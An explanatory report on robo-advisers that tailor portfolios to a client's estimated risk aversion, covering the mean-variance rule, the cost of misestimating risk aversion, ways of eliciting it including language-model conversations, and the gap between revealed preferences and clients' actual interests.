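# Robo-advisers that copy a client's risk preferences: whether they serve the client's interests, and how they have performed

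## What a robo-adviser does with a client's risk preference

A robo-adviser is software that recommends or manages an investment portfolio for a client with little or no human involvement. The client fills in an online questionnaire, and the software uses the answers to choose a mix of funds, usually cheap ones that track a market index. It then maintains that mix as prices move. Many robo-advisers copy the client's risk preference. They estimate how much risk the client accepts and compute the portfolio that someone with that attitude should want.

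The first robo-advisers appeared after the 2008 financial crisis. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) names two American start-ups, Betterment and Wealthfront, as the pioneers. Both accepted people whose savings fell below a human adviser's minimum. Vanguard and Charles Schwab, already among the largest US investment firms, then launched their own services and quickly won a large share of the market by signing up their existing customers.

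### The size of the business

Estimates of the industry's size differ by a factor of about three. The fund-research firm Morningstar (2025) put US digital advice at $634 billion to $754 billion in 2024, roughly 2% of the $36.8 trillion US retail market. *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets* (Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2026) cites a figure of close to two trillion for 2025 from the data company Statista. The trade publication The Wealth Advisor reports a count of more than $1 trillion by the wealth manager Condor Capital. Geography may explain part of the gap, since Morningstar covered only the United States. Definitions probably differ too, because many services now combine software with human planners and a count can include or exclude them.

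Individual companies report firmer numbers. Wealthfront (2026) reported $99.1 billion on its platform at the end of June 2026, including cash accounts as well as investment portfolios. Betterment lists more than a million customers and over $70 billion.

The business is large but much smaller than its early promoters expected. According to one 2015 forecast, robo-advisers would manage $2.2 trillion in the United States alone by 2020. But J.P. Morgan closed its service in 2023, and Goldman Sachs sold its own to Betterment a year later. The usual product today is a hybrid, in which software runs the portfolio and a person is available to answer questions. Firms are still entering the market with hybrids. *Why Edward Jones is finally chasing next-gen investors with a hybrid robo* (Shaw, 2026) describes a new service that the US brokerage Edward Jones is building around its branch advisers.

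### From answers to a portfolio

A robo-adviser starts by asking the client anywhere from a handful to more than a dozen questions. Most concern investment experience, feelings about losses and the likelihood of selling when prices drop, though Morningstar found no consensus among providers on what to ask. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) reports that Wealthfront asked how a client would react to a large loss in a falling market, and whether the client cared more about maximising gains, minimising losses or both equally. Wealthfront combined these answers with facts such as the years left until retirement and the ratio of after-tax income to expenses.

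The software condenses all this into a risk score, which it uses to choose one portfolio from a fixed set ordered by risk. At the end of 2024 Citi had five portfolios in its set, Fidelity eight, Schwab 12 and Wealthfront 20. A typical set might run from 90% shares and 10% bonds for the riskiest portfolio, through 60/40, to 40/60.

Outsiders rarely see how a provider turns a client's answers into a risk level, because the algorithms are usually proprietary. But Bianchi and Brière (2021), in *Robo-Advising for Small Investors*, had the exact rules of a service that a large French asset manager introduced into employee savings plans in August 2017. The service gave each employee a score and grouped the scores into intervals. It proposed the same exposure to shares for every score in an interval, and a higher exposure in the next interval up. Two employees with nearly identical answers could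 therefore receive different portfolios if their scores fell on opposite sides of a boundary.

The next step is rebalancing, which means trading to return a portfolio to its target mix after prices have moved. Suppose a client's target mix is $60 in shares and $40 in bonds. If shares rise by 30% and bond prices don't change, the client holds $78 in shares out of $118, or 66%. Many providers rebalance once a major holding drifts from its target by a set amount, such as five percentage points, so here the software would sell about $7 of shares and buy bonds. Some robo-advisers make these trades for the client, but the French robo-adviser sent an email alert and left the trade to the employee.

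None of these steps requires a language model. The software is normally a conventional optimiser or a lookup table, and in early 2025 Morningstar found no provider that expected to use AI to generate recommendations. That may be changing slightly, as Betterment lists custom portfolios "with AI insights" among its launches for August 2026.

### The portfolio rule

To turn a client's attitude to risk into a portfolio, a robo-adviser needs a formula for what the client wants. Most take it from mean-variance analysis, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. Capponi and colleagues cite an industry survey of more than 200 robo-advisers in which a large majority used this method.

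The method describes any portfolio by two numbers. Its *expected return*, E[R], is the average of its possible returns, weighted by their probabilities. Its *variance*, σ², is the expected squared difference between the return and that average. The square root of the variance, σ, is the *volatility*, which is in the same units as the return. If shares have an expected return of 8% a year and a volatility of 16%, and returns follow a bell curve, the return will be between −8% and +24% in about two years out of three.

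A client with *mean-variance preferences* values a portfolio by its expected return minus a penalty for variance:

U = E[R] − (γ/2) × σ²

The number γ (gamma) is the client's *risk aversion*. A higher γ means a heavier penalty, and so a more cautious person. (Alsabah and colleagues write the same formula with a single coefficient in place of γ/2.)

U is the guaranteed return that the client would accept in place of the risky portfolio, because a guaranteed return has no variance and therefore no penalty. Economists call this the *certainty equivalent*. Suppose that a safe account pays 3% and that shares have the same return and risk as above. For a client with γ = 2, a portfolio wholly in shares is worth a guaranteed return of 8% − 2.56%, or about 5.4%. For a client with γ = 4, it is worth 2.9%, slightly less than the safe account. A client with γ = 8 would accept a guaranteed loss of up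 to 2.2% to avoid holding only shares.

Few people need to choose between all and nothing, however. Let the client put a fraction w of the portfolio in shares and the rest in the safe account, which pays r. Write μ for the premium, the expected return on shares minus r. The mix then has an expected return of r + wμ and a variance of w²σ², where σ now stands for the volatility of shares, and the client values it at

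U(w) = r + wμ − (γ/2) × w²σ²

Adding shares raises the middle term in proportion to w, but the penalty grows with w squared, so at some point a further dollar in shares costs more than it brings. That point is where the slope of U is zero: μ − γwσ² = 0. Solving for w gives the rule:

w = μ / (γσ²)

The fraction to hold in shares is the premium (the expected return on shares minus the safe rate) divided by the client's risk aversion, γ, times the variance of share returns. With a premium of 5% and a volatility of 16%, the variance is 0.0256, so a client with γ = 4 should hold 0.05 / (4 × 0.0256), or about 49%, in shares. The table adds a more adventurous and a more cautious client, again with a safe rate of 3%.

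| Risk aversion γ | Fraction in shares | Expected return | Volatility | Certainty equivalent | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 7.9% | 15.6% | 5.4% | 0.31 |
| 4 | 49% | 5.4% | 7.8% | 4.2% | 0.31 |
| 8 | 24% | 4.2% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 0.31 |

The last column gives the *Sharpe ratio*, a portfolio's expected return above the safe rate divided by its volatility. It is the same in every row because moving money between shares and the safe account changes the excess return and the volatility by the same proportion. The Sharpe ratio therefore cannot show whether an adviser has used the right γ for a client, but the certainty equivalent can.

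It also shows how much a client loses when the adviser gets γ wrong. Suppose a client's true γ is 4. The correct portfolio is worth 1.2 percentage points a year more to this client than the safe account. If the adviser estimates γ at 8 and puts only 24% in shares, the client keeps three-quarters of that gain. If the adviser instead estimates γ at 2 and puts 98% in shares, the client loses the whole gain and would have been just as content with no shares. At least by this measure, overestimating a client's caution does less harm than underestimating it by the same factor.

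The premium and the volatility are also estimates. An adviser who expected a premium of 4% instead of 5% would cut the same client's allocation to shares from 49% to 39%. But the adviser uses the same market forecasts for every client. Under this rule, portfolios differ between clients because of γ, and that single estimate determines most of what each client holds.

Robo-advisers do not always follow the formula exactly. For γ = 1 the rule puts 195% of the client's money in shares, which would require borrowing, so an adviser that does not lend has to stop at 100%. According to Alsabah and colleagues, Schwab supplemented mean-variance analysis with a method that counts a loss twice as heavily as a gain of the same size. With many risky assets the rule becomes a matrix equation. If a safe asset is available and clients can hold the calculated amounts, every client should hold the risky assets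 in the same proportions, and γ determines only how much of that mix each client holds.

### What the adviser copies

A robo-adviser can copy at least three things about a client: their risk aversion, the set of assets they know, or their trading habits. The results can be very different depending on which it copies.

An adviser that copies a client's risk aversion, γ, takes only that from the client and everything else from its own models. A client who has only owned shares in three domestic companies will receive a broad mix of index funds, at the level of risk that the estimate of γ implies.

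Alternatively, the software could keep to the shares that the client already owns or follows and change only the amounts. That may feel more comfortable, but it keeps the portfolio as narrow as the client's experience. Suppose the familiar shares offer the same 5% premium but have a volatility of 30% because they are poorly diversified. For a client with γ = 4, the rule then allocates 14% of the client's money to shares, and the gain over the safe account falls from 1.2 percentage points a year to about 0.35, even though the estimate of γ is correct in both cases.

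Trading habits are the client's actual pattern of buying and selling, including any tendency to chase rising prices or to sell in a panic. Software that imitated them faithfully would panic on schedule. Alsabah and colleagues avoid this in their model of an adviser that learns γ by watching the client pick portfolios. They treat each choice as the client's true risk aversion plus a mistake, assume that the mistakes average out, and have the adviser pursue the average. (Copy trading, in which a person mirrors the trades of some other investor on an online platform, is a different product.)

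A simulated robot, such as the one researchers ran alongside the accounts of 20,622 Belgian investors, may share some of a client's traits and not others. So in this report, a "preference-copying adviser" means one that copies the client's risk aversion.

Not every commercial service fits that description. In *What Drives Robo-Advice?*, Scherer and Lehner collected the portfolios that one of the largest US robo-advisers recommended for 151,200 combinations of questionnaire answers. The recommended fraction in shares depended mainly on the type of goal and the time horizon. The recommendations included none of the adjustments that portfolio theory prescribes for investment prospects that change over time. Scherer and Lehner (2022) later studied 16 robo-advisers in Germany, with about 78% of that market's assets, and found only limited tailoring to the individual. For instance, the advisers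 largely ignored the size and riskiness of a client's future earnings.

Alsabah and colleagues report that Betterment took account of clients' age, income, goals and horizon but not their subjective tolerance for risk. In 2025, Morningstar still described Betterment's questionnaire as focused on when clients need their money and how much of it they need. This approach comes close to measuring *capacity for loss*, which is how much a client can lose before living standards or essential plans suffer, whatever the client's attitude to risk. E-Trade, by contrast, sorted clients by tolerance, using a short questionnaire that took no account of capacity.

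An adviser that copies γ succeeds almost automatically by its own measure. Lambrecht and colleagues, who built such an adviser for an experiment, remark that investors who follow it make decisions that are "optimal by construction". This is true when the certainty equivalent used to grade the portfolio contains the same γ that produced it. But the adviser can match the client's preference exactly and still leave the client worse off. Suppose a client with γ = 2 needs the money for a house deposit next year. The rule puts 98% in shares, and a year two standard deviations below the average would take about 23% of a deposit that would have stayed intact in a savings account.

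## How the adviser estimates the client's risk aversion

Nobody can observe γ directly, so an adviser has to infer it from what the client says or does, such as answers to a questionnaire, bets on a lottery, existing investments, ratings of proposed portfolios or a conversation. All of this evidence is noisy, and the portfolio rule determines how much the resulting errors harm the client.

### The cost of a wrong estimate

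Write w* for the best fraction to hold in shares, μ / (γσ²), so that μ = γσ²w*. Substitute this for μ in the formula for U(w), subtract U(w) from U(w*), and most of the terms cancel:

U(w*) − U(w) = (γ/2) × σ² × (w − w*)²

This is the client's yearly loss, in the same units as a guaranteed return. The γ in the formula is the client's true risk aversion. The adviser's estimate affects the loss only through w, the fraction the adviser chooses based on that estimate.

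The loss grows with the square of the distance from the best fraction, so small errors cost little. For a client with γ = 4 and shares with a volatility of 16%, holding ten percentage points too much or too little in shares costs about 0.05% a year. An error of 30 points costs 0.46%. The table shows how different estimates of γ affect this client, again assuming a premium of 5%, which makes the gain from the right portfolio 1.22% a year.

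| Adviser's estimate of γ | Fraction in shares | Yearly loss | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 1.22% | all |
| 3 | 65% | 0.14% | 11% |
| 4 (correct) | 49% | 0 | none |
| 6 | 33% | 0.14% | 11% |
| 8 | 24% | 0.31% | 25% |
| 16 | 12% | 0.69% | 56% |

The asymmetry arises because the rule divides by γ. Halving the estimate doubles the holding of shares, which adds 49 percentage points, while doubling the estimate halves the holding, which removes only 24. The first error moves the holding twice as far from the best fraction, so the loss is four times as large. An overestimate can at most lose the client the whole gain from investing, by leaving all the money in the safe account. An underestimate can lose more than that, and the loss stops growing only when all the client's money is in shares. If a client's true γ is 8 and the adviser estimates 2, the loss is about 5.5% a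 year, nine times the gain from the right portfolio.

An account statement does not show this loss. A client with risk aversion γ = 4 whose adviser puts 98% of the portfolio in shares will earn more on average than with the correct portfolio, but is worse off because of the extra risk, which the client would have paid to avoid.

Because U is linear in γ, an adviser who is unsure of γ does best to average its possible values and apply the rule to the average. Suppose γ is equally likely to be 2 or 8. The average is 5, which puts 39% in shares. Averaging the two portfolios instead would put 61% in shares, which is too much.

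### Questionnaires

A questionnaire gives the client a risk score, and the portfolio that the provider assigns to that score implies a γ. With the premium and volatility used here, a provider that puts a client 60% in shares is treating that client as having a γ of about 3.3.

Alsabah and colleagues collect several objections to questionnaires. A question about how the client would react to a large loss cannot reproduce the emotion of losing money. Charles Holt and Susan Laury found in 2002 that people tolerate more risk in hypothetical situations than in real ones, so a questionnaire can lead the adviser to take too much risk for the client. When Ken Yook and Robert Everett gave the same investors six standard questionnaires in 2003, the six results correlated only weakly. A client's portfolio may therefore depend on which provider's questionnaire the client filled in.

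People also change their answers to the same question. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey of households interviewed in 2007 and again in 2009. Both times, interviewers asked how much financial risk the person was willing to take and offered four answers, from "substantial" risks to none. Among the 3,712 households in which the same person answered twice, 41% chose a different answer the second time, and 7.5% moved by two levels or more. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position.

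The financial crisis fell between those interviews, so some of the change was probably genuine. But the average answer hardly changed, and Bakshi and colleagues found similar instability in a quieter period. They used data on 171 people from a study in Basel and Berlin who had rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, twice, six months apart. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.57, and 36% of people changed their rating by at least two points.

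If an answer is the person's true attitude plus random noise, a correlation of 0.47 means that slightly less than half of the variation in answers reflects real differences between people. An adviser should discount the answer accordingly, and discount it more if it already knows other facts about the client, because those facts predict part of the attitude. In the US survey, facts such as age, education, income and wealth predicted 21% of the variation in answers. The adviser should then give a weight of (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or 0.33, to the difference between the client's answer and the answer those facts predict. A one-level difference in the client's answer should therefore change the estimate by about a third of a level.

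Questionnaire answers also explain only part of the risk that people take. Bakshi and colleagues compared households with similar finances and found that a difference of one level on the four-level question was associated with a difference of 10.4 percentage points in the proportion of financial assets held in shares. The link was weaker still in a 2022 survey with a 0-to-10 scale, where the predicted holding was 26% for people who called themselves unwilling to take any risk and 37% for people who called themselves fully prepared to. Under the portfolio rule, those holdings correspond to a γ of 7.5 and 5.3, a small difference for people at opposite ends of the scale. Either the answers or the holdings are therefore a poor measure of γ, and probably both are, since many households rarely change their investments.

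One way to reduce some of the noise is to ask more questions about the same attitude and average the answers. Under a standard formula from test theory, three equally good questions, each with a reliability of 0.47, would have a combined reliability of 0.73. However, the extra questions have to measure the same thing. When Bakshi and colleagues gave language models a client's answers to three further questions about specific investments, the advice became more cautious but not detectably more stable relative to the differences between clients.

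### Lotteries with real money

Economists often prefer to watch people choose between gambles that pay out. Suppose an adviser offers a client a coin toss that raises their savings by 20% or cuts them by 10%. The average outcome is +5% and the variance is 0.0225, so a client with mean-variance preferences values the toss at 5% − (γ/2) × 2.25%, where γ is their risk aversion. A client who would give up the toss for a guaranteed 0.5%, but no less, has a γ of 4, and one who would need at least 2.75% has a γ of 2. Experimenters normally present a list of such choices in which the guaranteed amount rises from row to row, and note where the person switches to it. A client who prefers the toss to a guaranteed 0% but takes a guaranteed 1% has a γ between about 3.6 and 4.4.

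Providers won't stake a tenth of a client's savings on a coin toss, so lotteries with real payouts use small sums, and it is hard to infer from these how much risk a client would take with larger ones. Suppose a client with $37,500 invested prefers a certain $9 to a coin toss for $20 or nothing, which is an ordinary choice. If the adviser measures the gamble against the whole account, the choice implies a γ of 750, and the portfolio rule would put 0.3% of the money in shares. Researchers usually avoid this implausible result by treating the stake as if it were all the person owned, but they then have to assume that people are as cautious with a pension as they are with $20. Lambrecht and colleagues used a lottery task in their experiment on robo-advice.

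Using real payouts has not made measurements of risk aversion more consistent. A person's apparent preference for risk changes considerably with the task used to measure it, which experimental economists call the risk elicitation puzzle. Some of the inconsistency may come from confusion, because lists of lotteries are hard to follow. According to research reviewed by Bakshi and colleagues, survey answers are more stable over time than choices in behavioural tasks.

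### The client's own portfolios

An adviser could instead estimate risk aversion from the client's investment choices. In the model by Alsabah and colleagues, the adviser decides each month whether to invest using its current estimate or ask the client to pick a portfolio. It calculates γ from each choice by applying the portfolio rule in reverse. With the numbers used here, choosing 49% in shares gives a γ of 4, and choosing 65% gives a γ of 3. The adviser then averages these values so that the client's mistakes cancel out.

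Asking takes up the client's time, which Alsabah and colleagues assume to be one hour a month and value at $29.51, the hourly equivalent of the median US household income. Each time the adviser asks, that amounts to 0.08% of the client's money, based on their estimate of $37,500 for the average Betterment account. Their algorithm asks a fixed number of times in each market condition and then stops, because an adviser that never asks will keep investing on a bad estimate, while asking every month will waste the client's time.

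They tested it in 10,000 simulated runs under three market conditions (low, medium and high volatility). The clients made large mistakes. Their risk aversion could range from 2.2 to 8.3 (4.4 to 16.6 in the units used here), and the value implied by a single choice could be off by up to 3 in either direction. The adviser asked for a choice only five times in each condition, but within about two years its clients did almost as well as they would have with an adviser that knew their risk aversion from the start.

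The mathematical guarantee in the same paper would require far more questions, about 25,000 in each market condition, to find the exact value on a grid with steps of 0.1 with 95% confidence. Five are enough in practice because a slightly wrong estimate does little harm.

The simulated adviser also outperformed clients who invested alone. This was partly because the simulation charged lone investors the 0.08% cost of choosing every month, but charged the adviser's clients only when they were asked to choose. The adviser still did better when choosing was free, because it averaged out mistakes that the lone investors kept making.

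This method depends on the client's mistakes cancelling out. If a client always picks a safer portfolio than they would want on reflection, the adviser will include that bias in its estimate. The method also assumes that the adviser and the client expect the same returns. Suppose a client with a γ of 4 believes that the premium on shares is 2.5%, while the adviser believes that it is 5%. The client will pick 24% in shares, and the adviser will estimate a γ of 8 because it attributes the client's pessimism about the market to risk aversion. Asking more questions will make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

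*Inverse optimisation* applies the same idea to investments that the client already holds, so the adviser doesn't need to ask anything. With a single risky asset, the adviser solves the portfolio rule for risk aversion, which gives γ = μ / (wσ²). With hundreds of assets, usually no value of γ reproduces the holdings exactly. In *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization*, Yu, Wang and Dong (2020) search for the risk tolerance (the inverse of γ) whose best portfolio is closest to the observed one. They update the estimate as new holdings and prices arrive, and penalise large changes in it.

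Yu and colleagues tested the method on portfolios they had optimised for known risk tolerances, and it recovered the original values almost exactly. They also applied it to portfolios built by their own trading software and to ten years of mutual fund holdings, whose managers were at least trying to optimise. Households are a harder case because the method assumes that investors are rational and that their portfolios are close to the best available. A person who has 10% in shares because they never got round to investing the rest would appear to have a γ of about 20, and a person with no shares would appear infinitely cautious. An adviser that relied on these estimates would recommend more or less what the client already had.

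### Comparisons and scores

Most people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer than to construct a portfolio. In *A Robo-Advisor System*, Chen and Liu (2024) have the client choose one lottery from each of several pairs, such as a 1% chance of winning 500,000 yuan and a 50% chance of winning 5,000. The first pays 5,000 yuan on average and the second 2,500, so a client who picks the second gives up half the expected money for a better chance of winning something. The adviser uses ratings from earlier users to identify the most informative pairs, so that a new client can answer fewer questions.

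This method produces a *utility function*, a curve showing how much the client values each possible sum of money, instead of a single γ. The software then recommends the portfolio with the highest average utility, calculated from past market returns. This method can represent preferences that don't fit the mean-variance formula, but many curves can fit the same handful of choices. Chen and Liu offer a pessimistic, an optimistic and a neutral way of selecting one, so part of what looks like the client's preference is the designer's decision. None of the ten lotteries in their example can lose money, so the software has to infer the client's attitude to losses, which is surely what matters most when share prices fall, from questions about prizes.

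*PreFER* (Wang and Wong, October 2026) proposed that clients score recommendations. The adviser starts with a guess at γ and describes the resulting investment in terms of possible gains and losses and their probabilities. The client either accepts it or scores it and says whether it is too cautious or too aggressive. The adviser then works out which γ would explain the score and makes a new recommendation, repeating the process until the client gives a score above an agreed threshold.

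Wang and Wong treat the score as the probability that the client would accept the advice, and prove that the score falls steadily as the adviser's guess moves away from the true γ. If clients could score without error, one round would be enough. If their scores contain random errors, the adviser has to average over several rounds. The error in the recommended portfolio shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many.

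Averaging a client's feedback can limit the effect of inaccurate responses. Wang and Wong simulated a client who had a 40% chance in each round of an emotional or health shock that made the feedback less accurate. In one run, an adviser that used only the latest feedback scored 99.4% in the fourth round and 43.1% in the fifth. With the same random numbers, the score of an adviser that averaged all past feedback rose from 90.6% to 97.6% between those rounds and finished at 99.7%.

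These simulations included no real clients. The proof assumes that the errors in a client's scores average zero, which may not be true of real clients. If the adviser's opening recommendation influences what the client thinks is normal, all later scores will be biased in the same direction, and averaging them won't remove the bias. The method also stops at the first recommendation the client finds acceptable, which may not be the best one.

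### Conversation with a language model

An adviser that talks with a client can in principle explain a term, notice a contradiction and ask again, which a form cannot do. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* with 64 people recruited at a university, of whom 60 provided usable data. Each participant read a short story about an invented investor and played that person in a chat with a language model. The model had to ask questions to discover three preferences given in the story, such as a preference for steady dividends. A human financial expert did the same task with a few of the participants.

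The expert correctly identified 85% of the preferences and the model 70%, while guessing would have identified about half. For a growth-oriented investor, both identified 78%, and for a conservative investor, the model did only slightly worse than the expert. For a risk-taking investor who looked for undervalued companies, the expert identified 89% and the model 53%, barely better than guessing.

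Conflicting wishes caused much of the trouble. One typical participant asked for shares in companies that sell non-essential consumer goods, whose sales rise and fall with the economy, but also for shares that do not depend on the economic cycle. When clients were unsure or contradicted themselves, the model was more likely to record preferences they had never expressed. Some participants also confused basic terms, such as growth shares and value shares, and the model didn't catch the mistake.

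The participants then discussed four companies with the model and ranked them as investments. Takayanagi and colleagues compared each ranking with an expert's ranking for the same invented investor, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and negative when the order tends to be reversed. When the model had no information about the client, the correlation was 0.11. With a profile that captured more than half of the client's preferences, it rose to 0.48. With a worse profile it was −0.23, so these participants would have done better without the conversation.

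Participants rated the personalised adviser and the uninformed one about the same on six of seven measures, including trust and satisfaction. In a separate comparison, they were more willing to use a model with an extroverted manner than one with a conscientious manner, although their rankings were worse after talking to the extroverted model (0.12, against 0.26 for the conscientious one).

Takayanagi and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, which was a small model by 2024 standards and is very weak by current ones. Current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The participants' inability to recognise bad advice is more worrying, because using a better model would not improve their judgement. However, they were acting out somebody else's preferences with no money at stake, and people might notice more when investing their own savings.

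Other researchers give language models the facts about a client and examine the risk profiles they produce. Hens and Nordlie (2024), in *How good are LLMs in risk profiling?*, compared profiles from ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard with those from bank experts. In half of the client cases, the profiles showed no statistically significant difference, and the differences in the other cases had little economic importance. However, the models explained their profiles poorly. According to a University of Zurich summary (2025), the models often used simple rules and missed important details about the client.

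Newer models also use simple rules. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented clients and a menu of 20 investments, then measured which client characteristics predicted the recommendations. For most models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for between 57% and 88% of the predictive weight, and income for very little. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, weighted the characteristics more evenly. A model that relies this heavily on one stated preference works much like a one-question questionnaire, so any noise in the client's answer affects its recommendation.

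Bakshi and colleagues measured how much noise in people's answers about risk affects the recommendation. In October 2026 they gave seven current models the profiles of 800 real households from the US survey and asked twice for a recommended percentage in shares. The two requests differed only in whether they included the person's 2007 or 2009 answer about risk. When the answer had changed, the recommendation moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical request moved it by 4 points at most. If one of the two answers was right, a client with γ = 4 would lose more than a third of the gain from investing because of a 30-point error.

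It is harder to establish whether the models overreact, since advice should change when a client's preference does. The authors estimate that the recommendations changed 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as they would have if the models had discounted the answers for their unreliability. This estimate assumes that a model doesn't discount an answer when told that it is very reliable. It also depends on how reliable the answers really are. If their reliability were 0.8, which is higher than any the authors know of for a single question, six of the models would still overreact by 30% to 50%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 would respond by roughly the right amount.

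The recommended portfolio also depends on which model the adviser uses. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), researchers at Bond University in Australia asked GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 to choose between portfolios with 30%, 60% and 90% in shares for 1,000 invented clients. When asked five times, each model gave the same answer every time for 83% to 92% of the clients, but all three models agreed on only 72.9% of them. Claude chose a riskier portfolio than GPT for 253 clients and a safer one for three. Claude recommended more risk for education savings than for retirement savings, while the other two recommended less.

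*Investor risk profiles of large language models* (Cho, Bae and Kim, 2026) found that models differ when they answer a risk questionnaire as themselves. Gemini came out as moderate, Llama as more conservative and GPT as moderately aggressive. These defaults could affect a model's advice when a client leaves out information.

Bakshi and colleagues tried warning the models that answers about risk are unreliable. Most models' recommendations became steadier, but largely because the models moved everyone towards a middling portfolio. Clients who had said they would take no financial risk were advised to hold 22% in shares on average, up from 4%. By the cost formula, this change costs a client who answered accurately much more than it saves one who ticked the wrong box. Holding 22% costs a client for whom 4% is right about 2% a year, while holding 4% costs a client who should have about 24% about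 0.4% a year.

Asking the client before advising worked better. In another test, Bakshi and colleagues showed the models an earlier answer and a new one that was one level away, and had them ask the client which was right. When the client said the new answer was a mistake, the recommendation ended up within 1.9 points of the original on average, compared with 33.5 points when the models advised without asking. When the client confirmed the change, the models followed it fully. This was the best case, because the replies were scripted and perfectly clear, while a real client may not know which answer was the mistake.

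## When a client's risk preference differs from the client's interests

Even an adviser that knew γ exactly could harm a client by acting on it. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) call the tastes that would explain a person's choices *revealed preferences*, and those that represent the person's actual interests *normative preferences*. Economists usually assume that the two are the same, and a preference-copying adviser relies on that assumption.

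### The case for copying

Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, lists four common reasons for deferring to people about their own good. On one view, a person's good consists in getting what they prefer. Even if that is wrong, people usually know better than an outside expert what is good for them. Liberals add that authorities should stay neutral between ideas of a good life. Finally, overriding someone's judgement may be wrong, as an insult or an intrusion, even when it turns out well.

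People also differ in their attitudes to risk in ways that no expert can call mistaken. Thoma's example is a Cookie Monster who values every cookie equally, however many he has already had. Offered either 47 cookies for certain or a coin toss for 100 or none, he takes the 47, although the toss yields 50 on average. His cousin values cookies in the same way but takes the toss. Both choices are reasonable, so forcing the toss on the Cookie Monster would only replace his attitude to risk with another.

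An adviser that ignores γ does this to all its clients. Suppose it puts 60% of every client's money in shares. With the premium of 5% and volatility of 16% used so far, a client with γ = 8 should hold 24%. The extra shares cost this client 1.3% a year, about twice the gain from holding 24%, so the client would be better off with a savings account.

The usual reply is that an adviser should defer to a client's ends but not always to their means. Many economists accept intervention only if it helps people get what they themselves want, for instance by correcting a false belief. Thoma calls this *means paternalism*. A robo-adviser that copies preferences already does this in a mild form when it replaces a client's shares in three domestic companies with index funds.

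It is less obvious whether γ is an end or a means. Thoma argues that a risk attitude may be only a means to the client's ends, but that an adviser should still defer to it because several attitudes are reasonable and the adviser has no better one to offer. This seems right when the adviser's only objection is that the client is timid, but it is less convincing when the client's apparent γ comes from a misunderstanding.

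### Choices that contain mistakes

Some workers invest all their retirement savings in their employer's shares. An adviser that inferred their risk preference, γ, from those holdings would conclude that they like risk. But in surveys that Beshears and colleagues cite, workers on average rated their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund. Many of those who invested this way may have been trying to avoid risk.

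Beshears and colleagues list five conditions under which a person's choices are a poor guide to their interests: the choice is passive, it is complex, the person has little experience of it, someone is marketing an option, or the costs and benefits fall at different times. Decisions about retirement saving can easily meet all five.

The clearest evidence is for passive choice. At four US companies, 25% to 43% of employees were in the retirement plan six months after being hired if they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% if the company enrolled them unless they objected. Laibson (2010) gave intermediate rates for a typical firm, with 50% participating when employees could join by ticking a box and 70% when they had to choose whether to join. These rates differ so much by enrollment method that they can't all reflect what employees wanted.

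Complexity directly affects how much risk people take. Across US retirement plans, every ten extra funds on the menu was associated with an allocation to shares that was 3.3 percentage points lower. If the longer menu caused the difference, ten extra funds would reduce a 49% holding to 45.7%, and an adviser would infer a γ of about 4.3 instead of 4, even though the client had not become more cautious.

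People can make contradictory choices at different times even when they understand those choices perfectly. Suppose a worker gives everything after today half the weight of today. Saving means losing 4 units of satisfaction at the time and gaining 6 later. When the worker plans in advance, the loss counts as 2 and the gain as 3, so the worker intends to save. On the day, the loss counts as 4 and the gain still counts as 3, so the worker doesn't save. At one company, two-thirds of survey respondents said they saved too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did.

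Some clients also make more mistakes than others. In *Risk Information and Retirement Investment Choices Under Prospect Theory*, Bateman, Lai and Stevens asked people to rank retirement portfolios and found that both risk preferences and the tendency to make errors varied with financial literacy. An adviser that closely copies clients' choices may therefore do worst for the clients who most need advice.

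The difficulty with this approach is deciding what counts as a mistake. Thoma imagines two people who make exactly the same choices, avoiding the same gambles. One cares about never making a loss. The other cares only about the final sum, but reacts badly when someone describes an outcome as a loss. An adviser that sees only their choices cannot tell them apart. Correcting those choices might help the second person, but would override what the first person values.

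In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to avoid the problem by judging welfare from choices without assuming any underlying utility. Roughly, option x is better for a person than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, however the options are presented. Bernheim and Rangel call features of the presentation, such as the default or the time of choosing, *ancillary conditions*. These may affect the choice but are not part of what the person receives.

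Suppose a client can choose among portfolios with 30%, 60% and 90% in shares. After seeing a chart of one-year returns, the client always takes the safest portfolio on offer. After seeing 20-year returns, the client takes 60% whenever it is available and prefers 30% to 90%. The client never picks 90% when something safer is available, so both other portfolios are better than 90%. The choices between 30% and 60% conflict, so Bernheim and Rangel leave those two unranked. Under the portfolio rule, the client's γ lies between 3.3 and 6.5.

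The criterion can leave a range of acceptable portfolios, but software has to recommend one. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices made in confusion or under manipulation, which can narrow the range. But the analyst then needs evidence of confusion, which reopens the argument about what counts as a mistake. The criterion can also miss mistakes that people make consistently. If workers think their employer's shares are safe whatever chart they see, it will accept their choices unless the analyst discards them.

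Harrison and Ross, in *Varieties of Paternalism and the Heterogeneity of Utility Structures*, look for mistakes by comparing people's choices in a simple setting with their choices in a complicated one. A South African fund retailer hired them in 2014 because its customers kept buying suitable funds and then selling them during predictable falls. They recruited 193 university employees and estimated each person's attitude to risk from 50 choices between lotteries, one of which paid out. Each person then divided 65 rand among eight simulated funds. Harrison and Ross calculated each person's welfare loss as the certainty equivalent of the best portfolio for that person's measured attitude to risk, minus the certainty equivalent of the portfolio the person had chosen.

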